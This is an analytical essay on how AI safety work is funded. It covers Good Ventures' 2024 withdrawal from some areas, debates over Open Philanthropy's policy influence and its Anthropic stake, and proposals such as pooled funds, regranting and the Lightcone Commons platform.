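In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one programme. Every new area took some of its leaders' time, and the foundation had expanded until they were stretched too thin. It said the decision was its own, that the work was still valuable, and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

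Habryka put Good Ventures' grants across all causes at about $600 million a year, so 5% of that would be about $30 million. That is a small change for Good Ventures but almost as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away in a year.

Moskovitz added in the discussion that when money seemed almost unlimited, he had wrongly assumed that attention, energy and political influence were too. He withdrew mainly from areas where he had little conviction and expected the most trouble. Several people took this to mean that he was protecting his reputation, an explanation he thought far too narrow. He also no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, a movement centred on LessWrong that aims to improve how people reason. Many early AI safety researchers had come from that community.

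Neither organisation published a list of the affected areas, but participants and later statements identify most of the work related to AI.

| Work | What changed in 2024 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds (whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration) | Good Ventures declined to fund an area that Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to explore | Longview helped to build the field, and Good Ventures reopened it in October 2025 |
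| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong | Lost access to Good Ventures' money, including for AI safety | Moskovitz planned to use its grantmaking platform in 2026, which is not the same as funding Lightcone |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy | Good Ventures said it was not the right funder | Open Philanthropy referred projects elsewhere, and Good Ventures became more open in October 2025 |
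| Research on humanity's long-term strategy | Apparently restricted | Good Ventures began considering it case by case in October 2025 |

Replacement funding was uneven. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* speculatively estimates that the research group Rethink Priorities probably lost significant support for work on digital minds. The group raised some money from others but had no long-term commitments. Coefficient Giving provides 72% of funding across the whole field. If Good Ventures had provided that share of an area's funding and then withdrawn, the remaining donors would have had to give 3.6 times as much as before to keep spending level.

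Habryka's strongest objection was that Good Ventures had excluded organisations as well as subjects. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still supported, but could not get a grant for it. Moskovitz accepted that he had needed "broad strokes" because he couldn't get to know every grantee. A donor is entitled to make that choice, but a group in Lightcone's position can't win a grant by improving its AI safety work, and other donors may assume it was refused because the work was poor.

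The consequences for conservative AI policy are still in dispute. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy would fund nothing even slightly right of centre. Muehlhauser called this far too strong. He said the boundaries were fuzzy, Good Ventures paid for plenty of work that engaged with Republicans, and other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions. His team had searched for years and found few projects good enough to recommend.

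Both could be right, since few people will leave a job to found a conservative AI policy group if they believe the field's main donor won't fund it. Muehlhauser would then see a shortage of projects that his donor's preferences had helped cause. In the three-input model, a donor's restrictions reduce the number of fundable teams (*T*), even when other donors have money available.

A funder can do less damage when it leaves an area by giving grantees more notice. One participant compared Good Ventures' withdrawal to a mass layoff, which calls for more notice than a single dismissal because everyone starts looking for work at once. Grantees in an abandoned field likewise approach the same few donors at the same time. Good Ventures could have publicly named the areas it was leaving and promised each group a final grant that lasted long enough to find new support. Its partial return in 2025 helps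 future applicants, but people who had already changed careers may not come back.

### Influence on AI policy

When AI policy became prominent in 2023, journalists and others began to ask whether Open Philanthropy had too much influence over the debate. It funded research on the risks, organisations that proposed rules, and programmes that placed people in government offices. To a critic, several people and groups that seemed independent had the same funder.

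Open Philanthropy's own account of its success partly supports the critics' charge that it influenced AI policy. Berger wrote in March 2024 that its grantees had contributed to Britain's AI Safety Summit and an American executive order on AI, and that policymakers would have been slower to act without its efforts to build the field. He and the critics disagreed mainly about whether this influence was legitimate and whether the risks were real.

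He welcomed hard questions about the funder's incentives and gave two answers. The first was that the funder's grantees and staff "disagree profoundly amongst themselves" about the risks and the remedies. One group it funded had reported that language models could help people with little training to develop new pathogens. Another, the research organisation RAND, found that current models didn't increase the risk.

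This answers the suspicion that Open Philanthropy was paying researchers to reach a single conclusion. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that one donor sets the agenda, because both groups were studying a danger that Open Philanthropy had chosen to take seriously. A researcher who thinks catastrophic risk is a distraction from present harms is less likely to get a grant from a programme devoted to it.

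His second answer was that he wanted more funders to join. By then, political opposition to AI safety regulation was growing. In 2024 a better organised lobby against it appeared, and California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to assess the risks of their models. Berger hadn't predicted opposition on this scale. He wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped, and noted that the first version of the Californian bill had mobilised some thoughtful opponents. Some of the resistance would have come anyway, since AI companies had much more at stake than before. But a dominant donor gives opponents an easy target, and an attack on the donor can discredit grantees who had nothing to do with the disputed policy.

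By 2026 Leicht was criticising the safety groups for acting too much alike. In June two members of Congress proposed a draft law that would have put stronger versions of state rules on advanced AI into federal law and, in exchange, overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against one of its sponsors. Leicht liked the draft but doubts it would have passed even with their support. He worries that politicians with unusual ideas about AI safety will now keep those ideas to themselves. He criticises the groups and their donors in general, so this is only indirect evidence about Coefficient Giving, but a field with more funders might have had at least one prominent group willing to defend the draft.

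### Financial ties to AI companies

The funder had personal ties to OpenAI when it made the 2017 grant. It gained a financial tie to Anthropic in 2021, when Moskovitz invested in the company's $124 million funding round. By mid-November 2025, the stake he held with Tuna was worth an estimated $500 million, according to Forbes India. The couple had moved it into a non-profit vehicle early that year so that any large return would go to philanthropy, and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

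Because of the transfer, the couple should not become personally richer if Anthropic does well, but a higher share price still gives them more to donate. In 2025 the stake equaled only about 2% of the combined total of Moskovitz's $11 billion fortune and the foundation's $10 billion. If the vehicle still holds the shares, they are probably worth far more now that Anthropic is listed.

That matters because Coefficient Giving pays people to test Anthropic's models and to propose rules the company would have to follow. There is no evidence that the stake has changed a grant. The vehicle could remove most of the remaining doubt by selling the shares on a published schedule, or by giving control of them to trustees who take no part in AI grants.

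Personal ties are harder to remove. Berger disclosed in 2026 that his wife had joined MATS, one of the funder's larger AI grantees, as a research manager. In a small field, people who fund, run and evaluate projects will often know each other. Disclosure helps, but the decision should also be left to someone without the tie. An organisation can instead refuse the money, as the Alignment Research Center did for a time because of conflicts of interest. It then competes for the small pool of other donations, which leaves less for groups that must rely on them.

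### More donors or more judges?

Coefficient Giving has spent heavily on finding other donors. Its partnerships team grew from two people to ten in 2025. The team advises donors who want to give at least $1 million a year, matches them with particular grants, and runs pooled funds. The first pooled fund, the Lead Exposure Action Fund, raised $104 million from Good Ventures, the Gates Foundation and others to give away over four years. The fund's staff can decide quickly, and grantees deal with one funder instead of six.

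So far, Coefficient Giving has raised money from other donors mostly for causes outside AI. Forbes India reports that these donors committed more than $200 million in 2025. They helped start the lead-exposure fund and another for economic growth and scientific progress. The total from other donors therefore makes Coefficient Giving's AI work look less dependent on Good Ventures than it probably is.

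Advice and pooled funds also bring in new money, but not necessarily new judgement. If two donors follow the same adviser, they will reject the same good projects. The table shows what independent judgement could add, assuming for illustration that each funder rejects 20% of good projects and accepts 10% of harmful ones.

| Independent funders | Chance that all reject a good project | Chance that at least one funds a harmful project |
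|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 27% |

A second funder who judges projects independently will fund most of the good ones that the first funder missed, but nearly doubles the chance that a harmful one gets money. One participant in the 2024 discussion made this point about FTX, which funded some things that embarrassed the whole field. Independent funders are therefore most valuable for research, where a bad grant usually only wastes money, and more dangerous for political campaigns.

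Habryka doubted that a second very large donor could get independent advice from Coefficient Giving, because its staff would still worry about what Moskovitz thought. He suggested that some staff should leave and set up a separate organisation if a donor of more than about $200 million appeared. Moskovitz replied that his power came from the lack of alternatives rather than from formal control, and that he would be happy to leave the board. Neither a separate organisation nor his departure from the board would solve the problem until there is another very large donor.

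Regranting could create separate judges of grants sooner. Moskovitz had once proposed endowing an independent body to choose grants, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. He had seen this happen in San Francisco, where many people blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney, Chesa Boudin, though his only connection was a 2019 grant to a group that backed Boudin years later. An endowment would still make the recipients more secure, because Good Ventures couldn't take the money back. An endowment that paid out 5% a year would need about $700 million to match what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025.

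If Coefficient Giving limited itself to half of each grantee's budget, it could give no more in total than all other donors combined. In 2025 that would have been at most $154 million instead of $400 million, even if every other donor had supported the same groups. Such a limit makes more sense for organisations whose independence is part of their value, such as those that audit AI companies.

A list of funders can also overstate how many independent sources of money an organisation has. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names both Coefficient Giving and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology among FAR.AI's principal supporters, but Open Philanthropy had committed about $102 million to that centre.

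### Telling other donors why

An easier remedy is for the largest funder to explain its refusals. Suppose that 200 projects apply to it and half are good. It assesses 100 on their merits, rejecting 10 of the 50 good ones and 40 of the 50 bad ones. It refuses the other 100 because they are in areas its donor has ruled out.

| Reason for refusal | Projects refused | Good projects among them | Chance that a refused project is good |
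|---|---|---|---|
| Judged too weak | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Outside the donor's areas | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Reason unknown | 150 | 60 | 40% |

Another donor who knows the reasons can start with the 100 projects that nobody has judged, instead of having to treat all 150 alike. Mowshowitz similarly advises donors to look for opportunities that others have missed for a reason the donor can identify.

Open Philanthropy already passed some governance proposals to other donors with the applicants' permission. It could also publish the areas its donors won't support without revealing anything about individual applicants. Moskovitz resisted this in 2024 because he thought each detail gave critics more to attack. That risk is real, but secrecy also has drawbacks. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka argues that Moskovitz originally trusted GiveWell with large sums because it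 let outsiders follow its reasoning. New donors may want the same openness from Coefficient Giving.

### Lightcone Commons

In 2026 Habryka launched a platform that lets funders share applications and costs while still making their own decisions. According to *Lightcone Commons*, he expected the first round to distribute about $20 million in grants, with recommendations due around 23 October and a new round every three months. Funders can read the applications and most of the evaluations before they commit any money. They can fund projects directly or follow evaluators they trust, and nobody can veto another funder's grant.

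When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets, so neither gains by waiting for the other to pay. Suppose one has $10 million and would give the project up to $150,000, while the other has $5 million and would give up to $90,000. The larger funder pays $60,000 of the first $90,000 and the smaller pays $30,000. The larger funder then pays the remaining $60,000 alone.

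Tallinn also made his $10 million conditional on $10 million from other people, which gave them a reason to contribute instead of relying on him. Tentative contributions, including Moskovitz's planned $5 million, totaled about $24 million. The two men would have supplied over 60% of that, so the platform's own funding was also concentrated at the start.

*Introducing Lightcone Commons* explains that funders can bring evaluators with them, which should widen the range of opinion over time. Two of the seven evaluators confirmed for the first round came from MIRI, and Habryka was another. The evaluators are independent of Coefficient Giving, but several have known each other for years and share many beliefs about AI. They also read each other's evaluations, which can correct mistakes or spread them. Each could record a first judgement before seeing anyone else's to reduce the risk of spreading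 mistakes.

Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, so a $1 million recommendation pays $20,000. The fee may attract good people who could not afford to volunteer, but evaluators earn nothing for a well-founded refusal. A fixed fee for each serious investigation would reward them whether or not they recommended a grant. Time is also a problem. Mowshowitz says he worked far more than the required hours for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and still couldn't investigate all the promising applications properly.

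The cost-splitting rule would not by itself make Coefficient Giving less dominant. If Coefficient Giving joined the platform with a budget of $1 billion, it would pay 99.5% of the cost of any project it shared with a $5 million donor. The platform's main advantage is that applicants whose projects Coefficient Giving has refused can reach many other funders with one application.

### Money from people at AI companies

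Wealth from Anthropic's listing could end Coefficient Giving's dominance. If the new gifts from Anthropic's founders came on top of everything in the 2026 table, at the high and low amounts considered earlier ($1.2 billion and $120 million a year), the shares would be as follows.

| New gifts each year | Coefficient Giving's share | Share from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
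| $120M | 52% | 19% |
| $1.2B | 33% | 48% |

In the second case, the field would rely less on Good Ventures but would get almost half its money from sources tied to two AI companies. The true share could be higher, because some of Longview's and Macroscopic's money may also come from people in the industry.

These donors could still widen the range of funded work. Employees know what happens inside the companies, and some are worried enough to pay for scrutiny of their own employer. Leicht thinks the employees' political views vary more than those of the existing safety groups. But when Anthropic wanted to support a political organisation, it found only a few with experienced staff. If new donors choose from the same short list, those groups will grow but won't become more varied.

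The danger is greatest for organisations that evaluate AI companies. A donor who still holds Anthropic shares loses money if an evaluator's report lowers the share price, and the evaluator can work this out even if the donor never mentions it. Selling the shares before donating the money removes this financial conflict, but not the donor's loyalty to former colleagues.

The Alignment Project partly separates researchers from the companies that fund them. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of its £27 million, or 21%, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. The project belongs to a government institute with an expert advisory board, so researchers don't have to ask OpenAI for a grant. The companies could still stop contributing if they disliked the results. An organisation that audits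 them would be safer with several years of funding in reserve and enough money from donors outside the industry to survive if the companies and their staff stopped giving.
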